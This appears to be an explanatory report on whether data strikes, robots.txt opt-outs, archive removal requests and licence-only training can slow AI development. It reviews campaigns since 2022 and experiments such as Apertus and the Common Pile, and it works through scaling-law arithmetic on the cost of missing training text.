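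Deleting past data is harder, because people usually need a legal right to deletion, such as the one in the EU's data protection law, and a company that carries out the request properly. Many people who leave a service don't try to delete their data. Vincent and colleagues cite research on the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of people who deleted the app also tried to close their account or remove their data.

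People can also redirect data to a competitor, a tactic known in the framework as conscious data contribution. A small group can achieve more this way than by striking, because the first data a company receives improves its product the most. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best performance it could reach with everyone's data. This tactic may suit someone who wants to punish a particular company, but if the competitor is also a frontier developer, sending it data does nothing to slow AI and may speed it up.

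Data poisoning is a different act, in which people supply misleading data instead of withholding data.

### Why one person's leverage shrinks

The more training data a model already has, the less it improves with each addition. Suppose, for illustration, that the avoidable part of a model's error is proportional to D^−0.3, where D is the amount of training data, and that everyone contributes equally. If one of ten contributors leaves, D falls by 10% and the avoidable error rises by about 3.2% (0.9^−0.3 ≈ 1.032). If one of ten million leaves, it rises by about 0.000003%. A million of them would have to leave together to raise it by 3.2%.

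The effect of a strike depends on the share of the data the strikers control, so a strike against a larger dataset needs more people to have the same effect. Vincent and colleagues conclude that a small strike may not matter to a company with billions of users. They draw on research into how performance grows with data and on simulated strikes, including one against film recommendations. A recommender learns a person's taste from that person's ratings, so strikers mainly spoil their own recommendations. Language models don't depend on individual contributors in this way, so the simulations are only a rough guide to how withholding text would affect them.

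The calculation also assumes that every tenth of the data is equally useful, but a few prolific people write much of the best material on many forums, and some facts appear in only a handful of documents. Vincent and colleagues therefore suggest targeted strikes, which recruit especially valuable contributors or withhold one kind of data. One person probably has negligible influence on a model's general language ability, which it can learn from almost any text, but may have considerable influence on what it learns about a subject that few people write about.

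### Expert and evaluation data

Vincent emphasises this exception in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026). He concedes that it is harder than ever for collective action to damage the general abilities of language models. But he argues that as companies use general models in more fields, they reach niches where a few experts hold the valuable data and are also the only people who can judge the model's answers. In such a niche, a person may again be one of ten contributors. He expects the strongest leverage to come from scarce evaluation data, the questions and expert judgements that developers use to test a model.

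Some of his evidence comes from research on human feedback, including OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this material to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A small amount of well-chosen human data can therefore have a disproportionately large effect on a model. But OpenAI hired these contractors and could have replaced any who refused.

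A strike by experts would work only if they were few, turned down paid work together, and knew things that a developer couldn't get from textbooks, journals or their colleagues. Experts on a rare disease or an obscure industrial process might meet these conditions. Experts in programming and mathematics are much less likely to, because developers employ their own and software can check many answers by running the code or verifying the proof. Experts probably have the least leverage in these two fields, which matter more to the pace of AI research than most niches do.

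Vincent expects developers to turn to licensed data, partnerships, synthetic data and private collections. He thinks this would only shift the leverage to whatever data is still scarce. His claim is plausible for particular products, but it rests on argument, and no expert strike has tested it.

Withholding evaluation data could slow sales, since a hospital might put off buying a medical model that no specialist had tested. But it could also backfire, because the developer could still train the model and would know less about its faults. Website refusals matter little here, because developers usually buy expert work directly from the people who do it.

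### Campaigns since 2022

#### Artists and do-not-train registries

In December 2022 artists filled the portfolio site ArtStation with images protesting AI-generated art. They wanted the site to remove such art or at least separate it from human work. ArtStation didn't ban AI-generated pictures, but it introduced a tag artists could use to ask developers not to train on their work. Nobody has shown that the protest itself changed any model's training.

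The start-up Spawning offered artists a do-not-train registry, where they could list works for developers to leave out of training data. Stability AI said it would honour the list when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 the list covered about 80 million images, equivalent to 1.4% of the image-text pairs in LAION's dataset. Most had been entered in bulk through image platforms. Of the campaigns described here, this one came closest to changing a training corpus, but no published comparison shows whether the missing images made the model worse or delayed it.

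#### The Reddit blackout

In 2023 Reddit announced charges for its API, which outside programs use to read posts in bulk. The new price put popular apps for reading the site at risk, and in June more than 8,000 Reddit forums went private or stopped accepting posts, most of them for two days. The moderators behind the protest wanted lower prices and protection for tools that they and blind users relied on. Reddit exempted some accessibility apps and moderation tools but kept its prices, and it threatened to replace moderators who kept their forums closed. The developer of Apollo, one of the best-known apps, shut it down.

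The Reddit blackout had no known effect on AI training, and a large effect was unlikely because Reddit still held every post while the forums were closed. The protesters were also opposing an API charge that limited AI companies' access. Reddit's management had justified the charge partly by saying that large companies shouldn't get its data for free. The charge probably restricted free collection more than the blackout did, and it helped Reddit sell the same posts to Google and OpenAI.

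#### Deletions on Stack Overflow

In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to its content. Some users deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. The site restored the answers, suspended some of the people involved, and went ahead with the partnership. Its terms allowed it to restore the answers because contributors grant a licence they can't revoke.

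Again, nobody has shown that the deletions affected training. Stack Overflow had published downloadable copies of its questions and answers for years, and AI developers had used them as training data long before the protest. If the deletions had lasted, they would mostly have hurt programmers looking for help. Vincent and colleagues had warned of this, expecting strikes involving shared resources such as Wikipedia to do substantially more harm than good.

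#### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a 2026 boycott, urged people to stop using ChatGPT. It gained attention while OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated with US government bodies, and its organisers claimed 1.5 million participants. According to *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, use of Claude seemed to surge at the same time, and the singer Katy Perry appeared to endorse switching to it. Vincent calls these signs noisy and doesn't endorse a campaign for or against any company.

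The 1.5 million figure comes from the campaign itself, and even an accurate count of participants wouldn't measure how much training data OpenAI lost. Users who had already switched off training in ChatGPT's settings took no training data away by leaving, and any who moved to Claude and allowed training there gave their data to another frontier developer. There is no known effect on OpenAI's training.

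Vincent points out that people can now switch chatbots easily because their data is mostly text and simple to export. That makes a boycott easier to join, but participants can switch back just as easily.

### Stock and flow

All these campaigns faced the same difficulty: the companies already had copies of much of the data. A site that refuses access today can stop developers and archives from collecting its new text, but they still have the text they collected before.

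FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens come from 96 editions of Common Crawl, an average of about 156 billion per edition. If a developer added twelve more editions of that size, but the owners of a tenth of the new text withheld it, the developer would have 16.7 trillion tokens instead of 16.9 trillion, a loss of 1.1%. This overstates the loss, because many pages recur from one edition to the next and the withholding sites' older articles are already in the dataset.

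A developer that holds a copy also has less reason to pay for one. In July 2026 three publishers, the novelist Scott Turow and his company sued Google over the books and articles it used to train Gemini. Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* reports that the complaint alleges Gemini's lead engineer said "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess". The document isn't public and no court has ruled on the claims. If the quotation is accurate, any strike by owners of old text has a serious weakness.

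The same complaint alleges that Google took some works from Common Crawl, which had copied them from pirate sites and subscription libraries. The publishers' own robots.txt files could not have prevented this. Mirrors, reposts and search indexes create more copies, and some of the indexes are for sale. Brave, a browser company, sells AI companies access to an index of more than 30 billion pages, and Search Engine Journal's *Brave Sells Its Search Index To AI* found that the index serves stored copies. Brave's crawler doesn't identify itself, so a site can keep it out only by excluding Google too.

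The *New York Times* sued Brave on 2 November 2026, alleging that Brave's customers could use copies of *Times* articles to train AI models as well as to answer questions (IBTimes UK, *New York Times Lawsuit Accuses Brave Browser of Scraping Paywalled Journalism*). No court has tested that claim. If it is right, a publisher's refusal might not keep even its new articles out of training data, because a company that sells an index can supply them along with old ones.

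More than 340 American local news sites limit the Internet Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis reported by Techdirt. Larger publishers had already done so because they feared AI companies would take their articles from the Archive. The Archive keeps what it collected earlier, so this restriction, too, only prevents new copies. It also leaves a gap in the historical record of towns that often have few other sources of local news.

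### Removal requests to Common Crawl

Publishers have also tried to reduce the stock of data already collected by asking Common Crawl, a web archive, to remove their articles. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* said the archive made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. Common Crawl agreed to remove the newspaper's articles and confirmed a similar request from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers and other rightholders.

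On 4 November 2025 *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who found articles from both still in Common Crawl's archive. The public search tool showed no entries for some sites that had asked for removal, but the underlying files still contained their pages. Reisner concluded that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, he also found that it had supplied AI companies with millions of paywalled articles.

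Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). It denied lying and said it can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools. It added that the search tools were never meant to confirm whether a page had been removed, and that nobody had claimed the process was instant or complete.

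The two accounts differ on Common Crawl's honesty, but they agree that the old files still contain the articles after a "removal", and that a developer who downloads those files directly to train a model gets the articles too.

The dispute over paywalls may also be partly about what counts as evading access restrictions. Common Crawl says it never does this and never logs in to sites. Some publishers send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script in the page to hide it from people who haven't paid, so a crawler that saves the page without running the script saves the whole article.

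In another announcement that November, the Dutch anti-piracy organisation BREIN said that Common Crawl was removing more than two million Dutch news articles, and Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reported that Common Crawl had complied. This is hard to reconcile with Common Crawl's explanation. If Common Crawl handled this request as it says it handles others, the articles disappeared from its search tools and future crawls but stayed in its existing files.

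Common Crawl could publish new versions of its old files without the disputed pages. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a complaint from the trade body Digital Content Next that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said much later that the cost of the technical work prevented it. This suggests that the obstacles are money and archival practice more than technical impossibility. In its letter of June 2026, Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it held. The organisation's director declined to comment on the letter.

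A few weeks earlier, 20 publishers including CNN, NBC and USA Today had opted out through another trade body, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). That body, the News/Media Alliance, lists its demands in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, including terms of use that prohibit AI training on the archive. Such terms would restrict only developers that follow them, but they could affect far more text than removing content one publisher at a time.

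Common Crawl publishes a registry of the opt-out requests it receives, partly because many users of its data didn't know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). One entry covers more than 900 news sites. A developer could use the registry to remove those sites from old editions of the crawl, though it doesn't oblige anyone to do so. The Swiss project Apertus applied this kind of retroactive filtering to its corpus.

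Common Crawl keeps adding to its archive. It released 2.16 billion pages in October 2026 and had already put a copy of its April crawl on Hugging Face as an experiment. Even if it rewrote every file, developers would still have the crawls they had downloaded and the corpora they had built from them, such as C4.

### What a trained model keeps

Even if every archive deleted a page, models that had already trained on it would stay the same. Each step of pretraining changes the model's weights, its internal numbers, roughly as follows:

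new weights = old weights − η × g

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss on the current batch of text rises fastest, and η sets the step size. The software calculates the next gradient from the new weights, so each step depends on all the earlier ones. It keeps no separate record of what one page contributed, and the developer can't subtract that contribution afterwards. The finished model runs without access to the page, so it can repeat a fact it learned there in 2023 long after the website has closed.

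The sure way to remove a page's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which for a large model can cost about as much as the original training. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it stops producing certain material, but further training or carefully chosen prompts can sometimes bring the material back.

A regulator can order a company to delete a model as well as the data it was trained on. Vincent and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. They call it "data laundering" when a company deletes the data but keeps the weights. The order is a useful precedent, but it concerned a small company's specialised models, and a regulator might hesitate to order the deletion of a chatbot with hundreds of millions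 of users. The *Bartz* settlement left Anthropic's models in place.

Deletion can still affect the next model if the developer removes the text from its corpus before training begins. Even then, some of the content may survive, because developers also train new models on text that older models generated.

### Text that developers still have to collect

A data strike is most effective when it withholds text too new to be in existing copies. An archive from 2024 can't include the result of a 2026 election, so a developer needs a newer source for its model to report the result. The developer doesn't have to train the model on that source, because the model can search the web when a user asks. An owner who wants to prevent this must refuse retrieval as well as training. Withholding recent news from a chatbot would make it less useful, but would hardly delay the next model.

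New code matters more to AI development. When developers change a software library's commands, a model that learned the old version keeps suggesting commands that no longer work. But developers want programmers to use their libraries, so few have a reason to withhold the code and instructions, and they usually publish both openly. A coding assistant can also read the instructions while it works.

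New discussion is harder to replace. Programmers discover by trial and error that a documented command fails on a certain machine, and somebody explains the fix on a forum. Earlier documentation can't contain that explanation. The forum may sell access to its posts, as Reddit and Stack Overflow do, so members can't be sure of withholding what they know from AI developers unless they stop posting.

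Many people have stopped posting publicly without any campaign. Questions on Stack Overflow fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, probably in large part because programmers asked the chatbot instead. This leaves less new public data, but the chatbot's developer privately receives the questions and often the users' reports of whether the answers worked. In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, Vincent advises people to opt out of training by default in their chatbot's settings. For someone who wants to withhold new discussion, that setting may now matter more than deleting old posts, because no other company or archive is likely to have a copy of their chatbot conversations.

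## Model performance without opted-out data

Opt-outs that developers obey slow AI only if models trained without the excluded text perform worse. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained small models with and without pages from sites that had opted out. They found almost no difference in general knowledge.

### The data compliance gap

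They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. For any given test:

gap = score with all collected data − score without opted-out data

The two models being compared must differ only in their training data. A positive performance gap then means that honoring the opt-outs made the model worse. The gap can change with the test, model size and amount of training, so a gap of zero for one model doesn't guarantee a gap of zero for another.

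Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, which included pages that Common Crawl had collected before their owners opted out. They removed every site that, as of January 2025, disallowed all crawlers or any of eleven AI crawlers and control tokens, which cut 8% of the dataset's tokens. The filter also removed sites that disallowed only ByteDance's Bytespider, so it probably removed more than either OpenAI or Google would lose by obeying the opt-outs that apply to that company.

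The filter hardly changed the mix of topics. The shares of news, science and technology in the corpus fell slightly, and the share of personal blogs rose.

The researchers then trained one model on each corpus, using 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. To simulate a refusal by the whole news industry, they trained a third model after also removing 1,158 news publishers, which cut the corpus by about another 4%. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, next to the score expected from guessing.

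| Test | Guessing | All data | Without opted-out sites | Also without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday concepts) | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
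| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | about 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Published average | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

The average gap is −0.3 points, so the model trained without opted-out data did slightly better. Removing the news publishers as well made almost no difference. The published average for the model trained without them is 42.6, although its ten scores average 42.75, the same as for the model trained with them.

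### Why the missing text was easy to replace

Fan and colleagues think that smaller publishers and reposts supply much of what the refusing sites withhold. To check, they searched both corpora for documents that share 50 consecutive words with pages from three refusing sites. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents matched the *New York Times*. After the filter removed the newspaper's own site, 0.267% still did, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. The rate fell from 0.702% to 0.637% for Medical Xpress, a health news site, and from 0.539% to 0.348% for Stack Exchange, the question-and-answer network that includes Stack Overflow.

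These matches have different causes. The researchers inspected the remaining overlaps with the *Times* and found that many were reposts, including an article about a quantum computing laboratory that another website had copied. Medical Xpress reprints material from universities and news agencies, so the same text is available from its original source or from other sites that carry it. The matches with Stack Exchange come mostly from users quoting something else, such as Poe's "The Raven", which is also on Wikiquote. Only the reposts are examples of an opt-out failing, because in the other cases the site that opted out was never the only source of the text.

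The researchers used Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by type, and expected a model trained without newspapers to do worse on political claims and on facts that change over time. It did no worse on either, and reposts probably explain this result too.

The model trained without opted-out data did do worse on two other types of question in Pinocchio: structured facts, which come from tables, lists and databases, and adversarial facts, where somebody has altered a claim to mislead the model. The researchers call the losses noticeable but show them only in a chart, without figures. They suggest that the science and medical sites that opted out contain many tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

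### The medical gap

Developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining, when the adjustments to the model get smaller and smaller. Fan and colleagues used this phase for a version of their experiment that needed less computation. They took a model trained only on permitted text and continued its training, either on more permitted text or on the same text with one group of opted-out sites put back. The groups, drawn from the 50 domains that lost the most documents, were ten news sites, nine medical sites, and six mathematics and science sites.

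Only the medical sites made a consistent difference. In the longer of two runs (1.7 trillion tokens in total), putting them back raised the score on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9, and the score on PubMedQA, a test drawn from biomedical papers, from 61.4 to 63.0. Putting the news sites back changed each score by only 0.2 points. In the shorter run (100 billion tokens in total), putting the medical sites back raised the Pinocchio score by 0.6 points and lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4.

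So the medical gap appears mainly with longer training, which makes it harder to extrapolate from short experiments. However, the researchers also report that the gaps across Pinocchio as a whole became less prominent in the longer training run.

The lack of a news effect here is weak evidence, because the researchers added very little news text. The refusing news sites held about 1 billion tokens and the medical sites about 10 billion. The researchers mixed in each group at its natural share of a 4.5-trillion-token corpus, so the final phase of 100 billion tokens included roughly 22 million tokens of news and 220 million of medical text.

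A developer that wants to sell a medical assistant has reason to care about a two-point gap, and could close it by licensing content from a few large publishers. The gap matters much less for the pace of AI development.

### Why equal scores may hide a loss

On several of the ten general tests, the models barely beat guessing. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing would score about 20%, and all three models scored between 20.2% and 20.8%. On MMLU, where guessing among four answers would score about 25%, the two main models both reached 32.0%. If a model is too small to do a test at all, leaving text out of its training data cannot affect its score, so equal scores on these tests don't show equal knowledge.

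WinoGrande also distorts the average. The model trained without opted-out sites scored 5.3 points higher on it than the model trained on all data, which accounts for more than its lead in the average. On the other nine tests, it averaged 41.1 against 41.4, doing worse on five, better on two and the same on two. A difference of 0.3 points is too small to establish a loss, but there is no reason to believe that excluding those sites helped.

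The third model was trained on a narrower corpus than the second but scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Challenge, which gives a rough idea of how much chance affects these scores. With only one model per corpus, a real gap of a point or two on a single test could easily go unnoticed.

A more serious limitation is that Fan and colleagues measured the effect of changing the mixture of training text, but not the effect of having less of it. The filter left 4.5 trillion tokens, and the models trained on 100 billion, about 2% of that, so the model trained without opted-out data still had as much text as the other one. A developer that already uses every good page it can find would also have less text if it honored opt-outs.

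The researchers leave open whether the gap grows with model size. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so removing a source could reduce their performance more. The researchers also couldn't properly measure reasoning in mathematics and science at 1.5 billion parameters, since their science test mostly covers facts.

Another of their experiments suggests that results from small models can understate the effect of opt-outs. They had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events in *New York Times* articles, with four answers each. The model trained on all data got 28.9% right and the one trained without opted-out sites got 27.5%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, got 89.8% without being shown the articles. A model of that size could in principle lose much of this knowledge if opted-out sites were excluded from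 its training data, unless it learned the same facts from other sites.

The experiment is good evidence that the opt-outs of January 2025 did little harm to the general knowledge of a small model when there was more than enough text to train it. It is much weaker evidence about large models, and almost no evidence about developers that are short of text.

### Apertus

Apertus, a larger project, followed the same rule. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released this family of language models in September 2025, with public weights, data and code. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Each was trained on 150 times as much text as the from-scratch experiment used, and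 the larger model has nearly 50 times as many parameters.

#### How retroactive filtering works

The team relied on existing crawls and applied today's refusals to yesterday's pages:

1. It ranked websites by how much text they contribute to FineWeb, which is in English, and to FineWeb-2, its multilingual counterpart.
2. It selected the top million domains from each ranking.
3. It downloaded the robots.txt of every selected site that was still online in January 2025.
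4. If the file blocked at least one AI crawler on the project's list, the team deleted that site's pages from all crawls between 2013 and 2024.
5. If no file was available, the team kept the pages.

If a newspaper first refused crawlers in 2024, the filter also removed its articles from 2015, which an ordinary crawler would have kept. But the filter covers only refusals in robots.txt. It keeps reposts, sites that block crawlers only at the server, and sites below the top million. It also treats a site that has gone offline as permitted, although its owner can no longer object.

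The filter reduced the larger of FineWeb-Edu's two versions, which is in English, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, a loss of about 8%. It reduced FineWeb-2, which covers other languages, from 47 to 45 trillion, a loss of about 4%, mainly of text in widely used European languages.

GPTBot was the most frequently refused crawler in both collections, followed by Common Crawl's crawler and then Google-Extended. ClaudeBot was fourth in the English collection, but Bytespider ranked just above it in the multilingual one. Only the order is informative, because the document counts behind it are far too small to account for the whole loss.

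The version of the *Apertus* report that appeared at a conference in July 2026 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) gives the same losses. It adds that the team also applied the opt-out rule after pretraining, excluding instruction datasets from providers that had opted out through robots.txt.

#### Scores against other models

The team compared its models, before instruction training, with others whose weights are public. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data for OLMo 2, but Meta and Alibaba do not publish theirs for Llama and Qwen. All figures are percentages, and the first two columns are averages over several tests.

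| Model | General language | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus model has higher averages than Llama 3.1 8B on both general language and factual tests, partly because several of the factual tests are multilingual, but it scores about two points lower on MMLU. The larger model performs about as well as similarly sized models on general language but much worse on facts, scoring 10.7 points below Llama 3.1 70B and 18.1 below Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU.

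Missing web pages can't easily explain why the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model scored lower than the smaller one on ARC, a test of school science (70.6 against 72.7), because both models learned from nearly the same text. This weakens an argument a campaigner might draw from the second result, that the larger model lags most because large models absorb more rare facts and so lose more when refusing sites are removed.

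The training settings are a more likely cause. When the team later continued training the larger model, it found that doubling the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, worked better. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, conclude that the original value was probably too small.

Apertus differs from its rivals in other ways that affect scores. About 40% of its pretraining text isn't in English, while OLMo 2 has no multilingual focus. The team used a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model to reduce its errors, and left 2% of tokens out of the loss to stop the model from memorising passages word for word. It also filtered out toxic pages and code without a permissive licence. Any of these choices could raise or lower a score by more than excluding opted-out data did.

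To isolate the effect of the opt-outs, someone would have to train a second Apertus on the same mixture with the opted-out pages left in. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 7,500 times as much as one of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, which probably explains why the controlled comparisons stop at small models.

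Still, Apertus shows that a developer can obey refusals and build a useful model. After text was excluded to honor every refusal in the robots.txt files of the largest sites, enough remained for a training run of 15 trillion tokens, and the smaller Apertus model matched a good model of the same size from a year earlier. It is harder to say whether such a developer could build the best model, because the comparison includes no proprietary systems from frontier developers.

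### Apertus 1.5 and the treatment of silence

In October 2026 the same project released Apertus 1.5, which adds images, audio and an optional mode for longer reasoning. Xu and colleagues continued training the original models, the smaller on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion. They report better results than the first version on nearly every test. The reasoning mode alone raised the smaller model's math scores by up to 20 points, far more than anyone has gained by restoring opted-out pages to the training data.

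The project again applied refusals retroactively, but the new models started from the weights of the old ones, which may already have learned from sites that refused after January 2025.

For images, the team had to decide how to treat sites whose preferences nobody had recorded, a problem that had been much less apparent with text. MINT-1T, a large public collection of web documents with their pictures, keeps each page's original address, so the team could look up the site in its database of robots.txt files. The team considered two rules. An exclusion rule drops images from sites that the database lists as refusing, and removes about 2% of the collection. A strict allowlist, here of data rather than crawlers, keeps images only from sites that appear in the database, and would discard about 96%. The team used the exclusion rule, as it had for text.

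The team built the database from the sites with the most text in FineWeb, so it has no entry for most sites that supply pictures. Many of those sites presumably allow training in their robots.txt, so the 96% does not measure refusal. The comparison does show, with real data, how much the result depends on the default for sites whose wishes are unknown.

Xu and colleagues report that filtering by site isn't technically possible for some image datasets. These datasets record only the address of the server that stores a picture, or the name of another dataset, so developers can't tell whose page the picture came from. A photographer's opt-out may therefore have no effect.

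### Training only on openly licensed text

A much stricter rule would let developers use only text that is in the public domain or carries an open licence, which lets anyone reuse the work, including for profit. Like an opt-in law, this rule would also exclude text whose owners never stated a preference.

Apertus doesn't meet the open-licence standard for its web text. Its datasets have permissive licences, but these cover the collections, and the people who wrote the individual pages usually keep their copyright. The project was stricter about code, for which Hernández-Cano and colleagues accepted only permissively licensed programs, some of them from the Common Pile, a corpus that applies the open-licence standard to everything in it.

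In 2025, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, government documents, encyclopaedias and code. To test it, they trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as the same-sized versions of Meta's first two Llama models, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of text without regard to licences. Comma was relatively strong on academic knowledge and programming and weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile contains less of the casual writing common on the web.

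This comparison is fairer than the one for Apertus because the models are similar in size and amount of training, though they still differ in design and in how carefully the developers filtered their data. It suggests that a developer could give up all unlicensed text and still match the Llama models of 2023. But later models of about the same size, such as Llama 3.1 8B, trained on around 15 trillion tokens and do considerably better. There is too little openly licensed text to train on that scale. Another such collection, Common Corpus, holds about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. To train on 15 trillion, a developer would have to repeat its text many times or generate more.

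A law that allowed only openly licensed text would therefore restrict developers much more than today's refusals do, mainly by limiting how much text they could use. But it would also let them train on some text that owners now try to withhold, such as the answers on Stack Exchange. The site publishes these under an open licence, so they are in the Common Pile, but it also disallows AI crawlers in robots.txt, so Fan and colleagues removed them from their permitted corpus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also left such data out of Apertus's instruction training, and they name Stack Exchange as an example of a source whose licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms.

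## The effect on frontier training

The models in the opt-out experiments always had enough text to train on, but a frontier developer may already use most of the good text it can find. If so, refusals would leave it with less to train on, and the harm to its models would depend on how easily it could replace what it lost.

### How much public text exists

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They started from the size of Google's index:

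stock = number of pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the index holds 250 billion pages, that an average page has 7,000 bytes of text, and that a token takes up 4 bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. All three figures are uncertain, especially the first, so they ran a simulation over the plausible ranges. It gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

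Much of this text is of little use for training. One estimate, based on published filtering experiments, is that developers can train on 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without significantly weakening the model. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Training on the same text more than once stretches the supply by an estimated factor of three to five. Including this repetition, the estimated "effective stock" is around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

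Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. The researchers combined this trend with a projection based on computing power and estimated that training sets would match the effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The 2028 date is the median. It comes sooner if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. It moves to 2027 if they use five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, and to 2025 if they use a hundred times.

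In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It has since changed the date, mainly because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers, and that models can learn from the same text several times. Similar findings could move the date again, even if nobody writes more text. The new forecast's date range has now begun, but outsiders can't check the prediction because several leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets.

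Training doesn't use text up, so a developer that reaches the limit keeps everything it has and loses only the option of making its next training set much larger. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource (Fortune, 2024), but the comparison doesn't fit in this respect.

Later work disagrees about how much this matters. In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI accepts that human text may run short by 2030 but expects synthetic data and other media to let training keep growing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, start from estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples each year. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*,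 writing that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck". Both groups design methods for training on scarce data, so their claims of scarcity are partly the motivation for that research and are not new measurements of how much text exists.

Villalobos and colleagues did not reduce their estimate of the data stock to account for refusals. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, removing 8% of the stock brings the median date forward by about five weeks, and removing half brings it forward by nine and a half months. Even a very large withdrawal would therefore change the date by less than the forecast's uncertainty.

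### The computing cost of missing text

A developer with less text can train a larger model instead. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) provides a formula for this trade, usually called the Chinchilla formula after a model that the researchers trained:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, about 1.69, is the error that remains however large the model and its training data become, because nobody can fully predict the next word. A is 406.4 and B is 410.7. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

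Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, close to the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024. The size term, A/N^0.34, is 0.0462, and the data term, B/D^0.28, is 0.0840. If the developer loses half its tokens at random, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The data term rises by a factor of 2^0.28, or 1.214, to 0.1020. That adds 0.0180 to the loss.
2. To cancel the increase, the size term has to fall from 0.0462 to 0.0282.
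3. The model must therefore be (0.0462 / 0.0282)^(1/0.34), or about 4.3, times as large.
4. It trains on half as many tokens, so the run needs 4.3 × 0.5, or about 2.1, times the computing power.

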